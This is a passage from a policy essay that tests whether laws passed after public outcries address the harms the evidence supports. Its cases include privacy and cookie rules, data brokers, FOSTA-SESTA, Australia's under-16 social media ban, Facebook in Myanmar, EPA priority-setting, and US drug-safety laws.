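California's privacy law has a similar history. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, filed a privacy initiative in autumn 2017 for the 2018 ballot. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Facebook had given $200,000 to the campaign against the initiative, but stopped supporting that campaign in April. Mactaggart collected about 629,000 signatures, far more than he needed.

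State legislators then offered to pass a similar law if he withdrew the initiative. They introduced the text on 21 June and passed it on 28 June, the last day he could withdraw. Mactaggart had a proposal ready when the opportunity to legislate came, and the scandal made that proposal much harder to oppose.

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents see the data a business holds about them, have some of it deleted and forbid its sale. Legislators added the right to deletion to Mactaggart's text. In exchange, they removed most of the right to sue that he had wanted, leaving consumers able to sue only over certain data breaches. The preamble mentions Cambridge Analytica, but the bargaining was mostly about how much companies would pay for breaking the rules.

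The law probably would not have stopped Cambridge Analytica. The company got its data from a personality quiz app that about 300,000 people installed. Facebook also let the app collect information about their friends, which brought the total to as many as 87 million people. Someone whose friend took a quiz had no reason to send anybody a deletion request. Facebook dealt with the cause more directly when it stopped giving apps this access, a change that took full effect in 2015.

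The harm was also probably smaller than people feared. Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the company's methods were mostly standard. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 review of field experiments found that campaign contact has almost no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. The regulator also found that the company had bought large amounts of commercial data about American voters, a trade that got much less attention than the quiz.

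### Why Europe has cookie banners

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some keep track of what is in a shopping basket, while others let advertising companies recognise the same person on thousands of sites. An EU directive of 2002 required sites to tell visitors about cookies and let them refuse. In 2009 the EU amended it to require consent first, except for cookies strictly necessary for a service the visitor has requested. Since 2018 the GDPR's stricter definition of consent has applied. Visitors must make a free and informed choice by a clear action, so a box ticked in advance does not count.

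No EU law requires a cookie banner, and a site that uses only necessary cookies doesn't need one. Many sites show banners rather than stop tracking visitors because tracking brings in money. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found in 2020 that American adverts shown to people who had opted out of tracking sold for 52% less. Veronica Marotta and colleagues estimated that cookies raised one publisher's revenue by only about 4%, so most of the gain may go to the companies between the advertiser and the publisher.

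Whether people consent to tracking depends largely on the design of the banner. Christine Utz and colleagues tested different banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They estimated in 2019 that fewer than 0.1% would agree to tracking by outside companies if every box started unticked and each purpose needed a separate choice. Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined banners on 680 popular British sites in 2020 and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. In their experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

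Few people will tick boxes for anything, so the 0.1% does not prove that everyone else objects to tracking. But if moving a button can change the answer of one person in five, most clicks on "accept" are poor evidence of an informed choice. The rule also does badly on the third question, about causes. It applies when a site stores or reads something on a device, much as the GM rules apply to a method of breeding. A counter that only measures a site's audience can therefore need the same permission as a tracker that follows people across the web. Refusing cookies can prevent some harmful uses of data, but visitors can't tell which ones.

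In November 2025 the Commission proposed a remedy in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. The Commission admitted that the existing approach had led to "consent fatigue", according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Under the proposal, people would set their preference once, for example in their browser, and most sites would have to follow it, though media companies would be exempt.

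The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, rejected the signal in the position it agreed on 21 October 2026. The Council would instead exempt six purposes from consent, including measuring adverts matched to the page rather than the person, and make sites wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany and France opposed the signal because they feared it would harm European businesses, according to Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and negotiations can begin only after that.

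The campaign group noyb blames lobbying by Google. It says that only 3 to 10% of people want tracking, while manipulative banners get up to 90% to agree, but it names no studies. A reasonable counterargument is that a browser signal would give the few companies that make browsers, the largest of which is Google, more power over publishers' income. But publishers' worries could justify careful rules for browser makers without preserving the banner. The page announcing the Council's position, Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), itself asks visitors to accept cookies that count them anonymously.

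### Apps, trackers and fines

Economists have measured the GDPR's side effects more thoroughly than its benefits. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by half.

They argue that the missing new apps matter most because developers can't predict which ones will succeed. If one new app in a thousand becomes popular, halving the number of new apps would then also halve the number of popular ones. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the GDPR would reduce the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long run. The estimate excludes any benefit from privacy. It also relies on comparing the shop before and after the law, with no similar market unaffected by the law as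 a control, so other changes at Google could explain part of the fall, though a loss half as large would still be serious.

Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz had a better comparison, using data from a company that tracked visitors to travel websites in Europe and elsewhere. After the GDPR, the company observed 12.5% fewer people on European sites than it otherwise would have, but it could follow the remaining ones for about 8% longer. The likely reason is that people who care about privacy used to delete their cookies, which made one person look like several short-lived visitors. Once they could refuse tracking, they disappeared from the data, which protected them and left a cleaner record of everyone else. Advertisers then paid more for each remaining person, which offset most of the lost revenue.

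Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside vendors that websites use for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after GDPR took effect, more than 27,000 leading sites used 15% fewer vendors on average for EU visitors. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, especially Google's and Facebook's, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Both overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted among advertising vendors. The law thus gave companies such as Facebook, which had fought it hard, an advantage over smaller rivals, at least for a while.

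The benefits are harder to count because nobody records leaks that did not happen or files that companies never kept, but single cases give some idea of them. In 2021 Norway's regulator fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner, roughly €6.5 million, for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. The same year, a senior American priest resigned after a Catholic news site used commercially available phone data to show that he used Grindr. People identified as gay can lose their jobs, their families or, in some countries, their lives. A rule against sharing such data addresses a severe harm, even if that harm affects few people.

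Regulators have also fined very large firms. The law firm DLA Piper counted almost €6 billion in GDPR fines by early 2025. Meta received the largest in 2023, €1.2 billion or about 1% of its annual revenue, for sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. Ireland's regulator handled the case because Meta has its European headquarters there. It had proposed no fine, but regulators from other countries overruled it. The fine does not require the United States to reform the surveillance that caused the problem.

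On the fourth question, the GDPR has probably somewhat reduced harm from the misuse of data in Europe. No study shows by how much, and for people who don't mind tracking, the lost apps could easily outweigh the gain. Much of that loss might have been avoidable, since the law covers nearly every use of data and a small developer needs a lot of legal advice to comply.

### Breaches, spies and brokers

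Some of the best rules produced by privacy scandals followed thefts of data. In 2002 hackers got into a California payroll database with details of about 265,000 state employees, including legislators. The state then became the first to require organisations to warn people whose data had leaked. Because of that law, the data broker ChoicePoint had to admit in 2005 that it had sold records on more than 160,000 people to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. Other states copied California, and by 2018 all 50 had such a law. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011 that these laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1%.

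That effect is modest, since a warning arrives after the thief has the data. Congress did better in 2018 by making credit freezes free, after hackers stole the records of 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. A freeze blocks lenders from seeing a person's credit file, which makes it much harder for a thief to borrow in that person's name. Freezes help prevent a large harm, but they protect only people who ask for them and do nothing about stolen card numbers.

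State surveillance changed less than one might expect after Snowden. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. A federal oversight board had found no counterterrorism investigation in which the program made a concrete difference. But governments can still buy data they are not allowed to collect themselves. According to a report to the US director of national intelligence, declassified in 2023, intelligence agencies buy commercial data that can reveal sensitive details about almost anyone.

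The largest gap in American law is in its coverage of the brokers who sell this data. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought information about serving members of the US military for as little as 12 cents per person. The GDPR covers brokers, but enforcement has been weak. In 2024 an American broker gave German journalists a free sample of 3.6 billion location records from phones in Germany, which allowed them to follow individuals from home to work.

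California has done the most to close the gap, and no single famous scandal seems to have prompted its law. The Delete Act of 2023 led to a state website, DROP, where residents can ask every registered broker to delete their data with one request. Before that, people had to find each broker's own form. Jackson (2026), in *California's Privacy Delete Button*, notes that reporters caught 35 brokers hiding their deletion pages from Google's search results.

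The site opened in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. Just over 300,000 people had signed up by mid-July, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026). By early October, more than 550,000 had, according to *DROP FAQ* (2026) from CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency. At least one broker had deleted data for 99% of them, and at least 100 of the 650 or so registered brokers had done so for 70%. These are good results for a new system.

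A related gap will close in January 2027. The 2018 privacy act lets a business keep data it obtained from someone other than the consumer, even after a deletion request. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) explains that a law signed in September 2026 will end this exception. The law will make the existing deletion right much more useful, though it won't give people any say over data they don't know about.

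DROP still leaves most Californians exposed because it protects only people who sign up, and its users make up about 1.4% of the state's population. A ban on selling the most dangerous data, such as precise location, would protect the rest without requiring them to fill out a form. DROP also exempts information from public records. These can include property records that show where a homeowner lives, so a broker may still be able to sell the address to a stalker.

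## Do laws on social media address the harms the evidence supports?

Critics blame social media for harms as different as sex trafficking, teenage depression and ethnic killing. Two of the best-known laws against these harms are a 2018 American law that made websites liable for promoting prostitution and Australia's ban on accounts for children under 16, which took effect in December 2025. Both address real dangers, but neither has clearly reduced them. Federal prosecutors had used the American law only once by 2021, and most Australian children under 16 are still on the platforms.

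Social media could harm teenagers in at least three ways. The hours they spend on it may leave them less time for sleep and friends. Design features such as endless feeds and notifications may make it hard to stop, or keep showing harmful posts to a vulnerable teenager. Strangers, including criminals, can also use it to contact teenagers. A law that addresses one of these harms may not reduce the others. For example, a time limit doesn't stop a blackmailer who needs only a few minutes.

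### The law against Backpage

Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, protects websites from most lawsuits and state charges over what their users post. The classified-ads site Backpage relied on it for years, and in 2016 a federal appeals court cited it in rejecting a lawsuit by three young women whom traffickers had advertised on the site when they were girls. The risk that angered people was real. Backpage was the largest online market for paid sex, and a Senate investigation found in 2017 that it had deleted words such as "teenage" from adverts before publishing them. The site also featured in 73% of the suspected child-trafficking reports that the public sent to America's national centre for missing children.

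Congress responded with a Senate bill, SESTA, and a House bill, FOSTA, and President Trump signed the combined law, FOSTA-SESTA, on 11 April 2018. It made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution. The maximum sentence is 10 years, or 25 if the case involves five or more people or reckless disregard of sex trafficking. The law also amended Section 230 to let states bring similar charges and trafficking victims sue (Roll Call, *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate*, 2021).

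The backlash shaped the law closely around its main target, the website Backpage. Senator John McCain said the law would "ensure companies like Backpage are brought to justice", as The New Republic recalls. But Section 230 had never protected anyone from federal criminal charges, and federal agents seized Backpage five days before Trump signed the law.

Three years later, *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that federal prosecutors had brought the new charge only once. Prosecutors said that it was new and that older laws were working well. Reason (2021), a libertarian magazine critical of the law, counts six federal cases against similar sites after 2018, five of them brought under other charges. A GAO official told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it may be premature to call the law useless. The law's maximum sentence is also higher than those for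 money laundering or racketeering.

Websites reacted much more than prosecutors did. Craigslist closed its personal ads section within days of the vote in Congress. GAO found that many site owners moved their platforms overseas and that buyers and sellers spread out across them, which made it harder for investigators to gather tips and evidence. The seizure and the law came less than a week apart, so nobody can say how much of this each caused.

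Many sex workers had opposed the law because they used these sites to check clients and share warnings about violent men. The campaign group Hacking//Hustling surveyed 98 sex workers online for a 2020 report. About 72% said their finances had become less stable, and 34% reported more violence from clients. The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not apply to sex workers in general, and the survey had no comparison group.

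A more dramatic estimate from before the law is harder to believe. In 2017 the economist Scott Cunningham and his colleagues calculated that the arrival of Craigslist's erotic adverts had cut murders of women by 17%. But Devon Brewer and colleagues had estimated that only about 3% of murdered American women were sex workers, so preventing all of those murders could not produce a 17% fall. Official records miss some sex workers, but probably not enough to explain the difference. It is still plausible that losing the sites made some women less safe, since someone who meets a client on the street has little time to check who he is.

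Nobody knows whether FOSTA-SESTA lowered total harm, which is the fourth of the five questions. There is some weak evidence that it hurt sex workers and hardly any that it protected trafficking victims.

### How much does social media harm teenagers' mental health?

In the CDC's surveys, the share of American high-school girls who felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of this rise. He points out that teenagers' mental health worsened in several countries at about the time they got smartphones, and that girls who spend five or more hours a day on social media are about three times as likely to be depressed as girls who spend none. He also argues that a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends, so teenagers stay even if they would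 all prefer to leave together. He therefore wants no social media before 16.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, psychologists then at Oxford, reached a much less alarming conclusion in 2019. They analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers in the United States and Britain in every reasonable way they could think of, to avoid picking the one that gave the most striking result. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Wearing glasses was more strongly associated with low well-being, and eating potatoes nearly as strongly. Haidt and his colleagues replied that the study had combined social media with television and computers, and that the association is several times larger for girls on social media.

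A small share of the variation can also be consistent with a large difference for a few people. Suppose 10% of teenagers are heavy users, and 30% of heavy users are depressed, compared with 15% of other teenagers. Heavy users would be twice as likely to be depressed, but heavy use would explain only about 1.5% of the variation in who is depressed. So the 0.4% figure does not show that social media is harmless.

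It does not show that social media causes harm either. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, objected in a 2024 review of Haidt's book that teenagers who are already unhappy may go online more. She also listed possible causes of distress among young Americans, such as guns, discrimination and economic hardship, and worried that alarm about phones would distract from them. Haidt answers that American problems cannot explain a decline in other countries.

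Experiments can separate cause from effect. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. In a larger experiment before the 2020 election, leaving Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

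These experiments studied adults. They also mostly removed one person at a time, so they may understate the effect of a whole group of friends leaving. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin avoided this second problem by comparing American students' mental health before and after Facebook opened to their colleges, which it did one after another from 2004. Mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations. That is not much larger than the effects on individuals, though Facebook in 2004 was a far simpler product than TikTok is now.

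The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population. They saw potential harm to some teenagers, and recommended design standards and better access to data for researchers. Australian evidence from just before the ban fits this fairly well. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, surveyed 365 young people with an average age of about 13. Those who had started using social media younger had more symptoms of anxiety and depression, but starting age explained only 3 to 5% of the variation, and having an account explained less than 2%.

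Social media therefore probably makes the average teenager slightly worse off and does serious harm to a minority. Lawmakers in 2024 were reasonable to worry about it, but the evidence that social media was the main cause of teenage depression was weak.

### Compulsion and blackmail

Total hours may also be a poor guide to who is at risk. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, conclude from a review of the research that risk depends more on a teenager's own vulnerability, compulsive use and the content that algorithms amplify than on time spent. Evidence on compulsive use is fairly good. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on social media. Nobody has measured the harm from particular features, such as endless feeds, nearly as well.

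The danger from criminals is easier to demonstrate because victims and police can describe what happened, so the evidence doesn't depend on correlations. In sextortion, a blackmailer tricks a teenager into sending a sexual image and then threatens to publish it. Between October 2021 and March 2023, American authorities identified at least 12,600 victims under 18, most of them boys, and at least 20 killed themselves. In Australia, a study for the government found that about 14% of children aged 10 to 15 had experienced grooming behaviour and more than half had experienced cyberbullying, according to the journal editorial *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026).

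### Australia's ban on accounts

The backlash shaped the content and timing of the Australian law. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, began work on a state ban after his wife read Haidt's book and told him to do something. News Corp's newspapers campaigned for a minimum age of 16. The company was also in dispute with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which had announced that it would stop paying Australian publishers for news. More than 140 academics and organisations signed a letter calling a ban "too blunt an instrument". Parliament passed the law on 29 November 2024, eight days after the government introduced it, and gave the public about one day to comment.

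Australia's law requires Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Threads, X, YouTube, Reddit, Twitch and Kick to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and their parents face no penalty, and parents cannot consent to an exception. The law exempts messaging services such as WhatsApp and online games such as Roblox. Children can still watch whatever a platform shows to people without accounts.

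Platforms can choose how to check ages, but Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, told them that asking users for their age is not enough. Some platforms estimate age from a selfie, while others ask for identity documents or infer age from a user's language, login patterns or friends. Early practice was poor, and eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* reports that children could repeat the same check until they got the result they wanted.

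### What the ban has changed so far

Platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December 2025, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. But Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, as Biometric Update notes, so many of these accounts must have been spare or abandoned.

Surveys of children give a better idea of the effect. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares answers from before the ban with a follow-up in March and April 2026. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. eSafety reported separately that the share who used social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

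In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 still used the restricted platforms after three months. They also compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over, who should be alike except that the ban covers only the younger ones. Use showed no clear jump at 16. But they had planned their sample to detect a gap of 45 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a gap of 10 or 20. Software that guesses age from a face also struggles to tell a boy of 15 from one of 16, so the ban may have its smallest effect around 16, where they made the comparison.

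A third study, *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), found a larger effect. Among the 507 teenagers surveyed, 64% of those aged 14 and 15 had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87% of those aged 16 to 18. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms as much as the older group, about 27% were complying with the ban. Three-quarters of banned teenagers said it was easy to get around.

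Bursztyn and colleagues, who include Cass Sunstein, also tested whether the ban could free teenagers from Haidt's trap. On average, banned teenagers said they would comply if 68% of their peers did, but they believed only 30% had. They also thought those who complied were less popular. The researchers predict compliance will probably fall. Two of them own shares in a company that makes tools for limiting phone use, though the company had no part in the study.

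Some evidence is more encouraging. In eSafety's survey, the share of children who thought most people their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%, and fewer felt that those without it were missing out. But the latest data are not encouraging. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, of whom 105 had kept or created an account. They spent about as much time on social media each day as a similar group had in 2024.

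Children's well-being has hardly changed either, but that is not yet evidence that leaving social media does not help. If a quarter of teenagers left, and each gained as much as the adults who left Facebook in 2020, the average improvement across all teenagers would be 0.015 standard deviations. A survey of 1,000 families could not detect an effect that small.

Substitution harm is possible but also looks small so far. Children reported using messaging services and online games more often, and Reddit, Pinterest and BeReal gained young users. More worryingly, the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%. Instagram makes teenagers' accounts private by default and limits messages from strangers, but a child who claims to be an adult loses those protections.

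The Australian government blames the companies. In June 2026 it announced plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and give eSafety more power to demand evidence (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). By October it was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube (Hutchinson, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*, 2026). Better age checks would probably raise compliance a good deal, because many children have never had to pass one.

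Other countries have not waited for the results of Australia's ban. Britain announced a ban for under-16s in June 2026, and France's National Assembly has passed one for under-15s. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye are moving towards similar laws. According to Central FM, a British minister told Sky News that his government would require "highly effective age assurance" instead of reasonable steps. That would address Australia's most obvious problem, but it would not stop teenagers from using an older sibling's account.

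### Juries and product design

Even a perfectly enforced age limit would leave the products unchanged, so teenagers would get the same endless feed when they turned sixteen. American courts have come closer to addressing product design, because Section 230 protects companies from lawsuits over users' posts but not necessarily over features the companies built themselves.

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The jury awarded her $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (Newsradio 600 KOGO, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The day before the Los Angeles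 verdict, a New Mexico jury had found against Meta in a case where the state accused it of exposing children to sexual predators and misleading the public about safety.

| | Time spent | Design features | Contact with strangers or criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTA-SESTA | No | No | Yes, but mainly adverts for paid sex |
| Australian ban | Yes, for children who comply | No, the features stay the same | Partly, since messaging and games are exempt |
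| Los Angeles verdict | Indirectly | Yes | No |
| New Mexico verdict | No | Partly | Yes |

A jury is not ideal for designing safety rules, because it hears one injured person's vivid story and decides whether a company harmed her without having to estimate how many other people the same feature harms or helps. Six million dollars is also trivial for Meta, but thousands of similar claims are pending, and together they could make it cheaper to change a feature than to defend it. Unlike an age limit, such a change could also help adults.

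### The harm in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, estimated from surveys in the refugee camps that at least 6,700 Rohingya died violently in the first month, including at least 730 children under five.

Most people in Myanmar used the internet through Facebook, which for years carried posts calling the Rohingya dogs or rapists and urging people to kill them. In 2014 a false rumour of rape spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. Researchers and local activists warned the company repeatedly, but Reuters found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing posts from Myanmar could speak Burmese, though the country had more than 7 million users. The *New York Times* later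 reported that as many as 700 military personnel had worked on a secret propaganda operation on the site.

The head of a UN investigation said in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role". That may be too strong, since the army had driven out large numbers of Rohingya in 1978 and in the early 1990s without Facebook. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz offer better evidence that such posts can cause violence, although it comes from Germany. They found that anti-refugee posts on Facebook predicted attacks on refugees in places with many Facebook users, and that the link disappeared during local internet outages. Even if Facebook contributed to only one in twenty of the deaths in that first month, that would be about 335 deaths.

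Western newspapers covered the refugees extensively, but lawmakers paid much less attention to Facebook's part in their suffering. Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018, the week Trump signed FOSTA-SESTA, and most of the questions were about Cambridge Analytica. Senator Patrick Leahy did ask about Myanmar, and Zuckerberg promised to hire dozens more Burmese speakers. Facebook removed the army chief's account in August, a year after the killings began, and admitted in November that it had not done enough.

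The Rohingya had no vote in any country that could regulate Facebook, which is probably the main reason for the neglect. The remedies were clear and not especially expensive: enough moderators who could read Burmese, and less promotion of posts that called for violence. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to public security, including those from their recommendation algorithms. Of Western laws, it comes closest to addressing what went wrong in Myanmar, but it protects only people in the EU.

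## Are these four cases typical, and what separates rules that hit from rules that miss?

The four backlashes so far may make this kind of regulation look worse than it is, because people write most about rules that went wrong. Europeans complain about cookie banners, but hardly anyone thinks about the US law requiring companies to test medicines for safety before selling them, which followed a public outcry over a medicine containing a chemical used in antifreeze. Looking at everything a regulator does would help correct for this, as would looking at alarms in other fields, including some that ended well.

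### An agency checks its own priorities

In 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked about 75 of its senior managers and experts which environmental problems were the most dangerous, and it published their answers in *Unfinished Business* (1987). According to Morgenstern's *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987), the staff divided the field into 31 problems and ranked them separately for cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature, and "welfare" losses such as haze and damaged materials. They worked for about nine months and often relied on their judgement because data were missing.

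Their rankings did not match the agency's efforts very well, as these examples show. The public concern column comes from national polls of the time.

| Problem | Remaining risk, according to EPA staff | Public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Pesticides | Mostly medium or high | Medium | Low |
| Indoor radon | High for health | Low | Low |
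| Global warming | High for nature and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |

Morgenstern, who directed EPA's policy office, concluded that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the staff's estimates of risk. GAO attributes part of the gap to the dozen or so environmental laws EPA has to carry out, which leave it little freedom to move money between problems. The public therefore influenced the agency largely through Congress. This is good evidence that the pull towards visible risks extends beyond a few famous scandals.

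The comparison has some weaknesses. The staff ranked the risk that remained after existing controls, so a problem could rank low because EPA was already spending a lot on it. Morgenstern thinks this was true of industrial water pollution, but he says hazardous waste looked fairly safe even without much past effort. The staff also ignored whether a risk was voluntary or fair, which matters a great deal to the public. They didn't consider how easily anyone could reduce a risk either. Radon, for example, has no polluter for EPA to fine.

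The mismatch was also partly a result of earlier success. Morgenstern recalls that when EPA opened in 1970, the most pressing problems were obvious: soot, smoke and raw sewage. About 20 million Americans joined the first Earth Day that April, and in December Congress passed a strict Clean Air Act with almost no opposition. EPA later estimated that the law had prevented about 205,000 early deaths in 1990 alone. The agency was evaluating its own work, but even a tenth of that figure would make the law one of the most successful products of public anger. By the time EPA's outside science advisers wrote *Reducing Risk* (1990), the country had applied the most obvious controls to the most obvious problems. Public anger may therefore be a better guide when a hazard is new to regulation than after twenty years of regulation, when the remaining dangers are harder to see.

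### What does it cost to save a year of life?

Regulators can also miss by spending too much on small risks. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. People tend to dread poisons more than car crashes, so this pattern is roughly what you would expect if fear guided spending.

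In a follow-up study, Tammy Tengs and John Graham calculated that moving money from the expensive measures to the cheap ones would save another 60,200 lives a year. Graham called the existing pattern "statistical murder", and critics of regulation repeated the number for years.

The law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002) found in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* that EPA had put into effect only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study. Tengs said that she and Graham had assumed no spending on just 20 of their 185 measures. They must therefore have assumed spending on at least 59 rules that never took effect, and money that wasn't being spent couldn't be moved to save lives elsewhere.

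The original table has a related problem. Nine of its ten most expensive measures were toxic controls that no regulator ever adopted. The most expensive, at $99 billion per year of life saved, would have limited chloroform from paper mills, and no agency had even proposed it. Some measures also appear twice with very different cost estimates. One analyst put the cost of controlling arsenic from glass factories at $2.3 million per year of life saved, and another put it at $51 million.

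Heinzerling also objects to how the studies count benefits. They leave out nonfatal illnesses and damage to nature. They also discount future benefits by 5% a year, so a death prevented in thirty years counts for less than a quarter of a death prevented today. Discounting makes pollution rules look worse because cancer usually takes decades to develop.

According to Heinzerling's *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), Tengs argued in her defence that experts had told her some companies adopted the controls voluntarily, and that a national panel on health economics recommended discounting. Heinzerling reasonably doubts that companies would volunteer to spend millions of dollars per life saved, but many economists would side with Tengs on discounting.

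Discounting over thirty years makes a toxic control look about 4.3 times as expensive, but the gap between toxic controls and injury prevention is 58-fold. Rules that were never adopted could explain much more of the gap. The table is therefore good evidence that fear of poisons leads officials to study some extremely expensive rules, but weak evidence that those rules become law, because regulators seem to have rejected many of the worst ones.

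### The medicine that tasted of raspberries

The clearest success is in American drug law. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug that treats infections, as a liquid, so its chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and smell, but not for safety. The law did not require safety tests. Within weeks the medicine had killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats.

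The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the name "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", selling it would have been legal. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six had caused all the deaths.

A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for years when the deaths got it moving. Congress then added a section requiring manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The outcry therefore affected both the timing and the content of the 1938 law, and the new section directly addressed the cause of the deaths. Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests would have revealed the poison.

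Some scientists now take a harsher view. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the testing rules of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that tied drug research to unreliable animal experiments. That may be a fair criticism of how regulators later used animal tests, but it doesn't fit a rule against selling medicines that nobody had tested for toxicity.

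### Thalidomide and the price of caution

The law of 1962 is harder to judge. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on high drug prices and on new drugs that did little good. He struggled to find enough votes until reports arrived from Europe that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe deformities in the babies of women who took it while pregnant. According to *Orphans in the Market*, Congress then passed a much-revised bill on safety and effectiveness that left out most of the measures on prices.

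The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, largely because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer, thought the evidence of safety was too weak. But the old law barely controlled experiments, and doctors did not have to tell patients that a drug was experimental. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, more than 2.5 million "experimental" thalidomide tablets went to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 624 of the patients were pregnant, and ten deformed babies were born to women who had taken the tablets early in pregnancy.

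The 1962 law required companies to clear their plans for human trials with the FDA and generally to get patients' consent. It also required them to prove, with well-controlled studies, that a drug worked. The trial rules addressed what had gone wrong in America, while the effectiveness requirement came from Kefauver's older campaign. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who argue that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the tragedy and has caused deaths ever since. They are mostly right that the effectiveness requirement would not have helped, since thalidomide did work as a sedative. But the trial rules did address a real harm, which they overlook, to American babies whose mothers took the drug in experiments.

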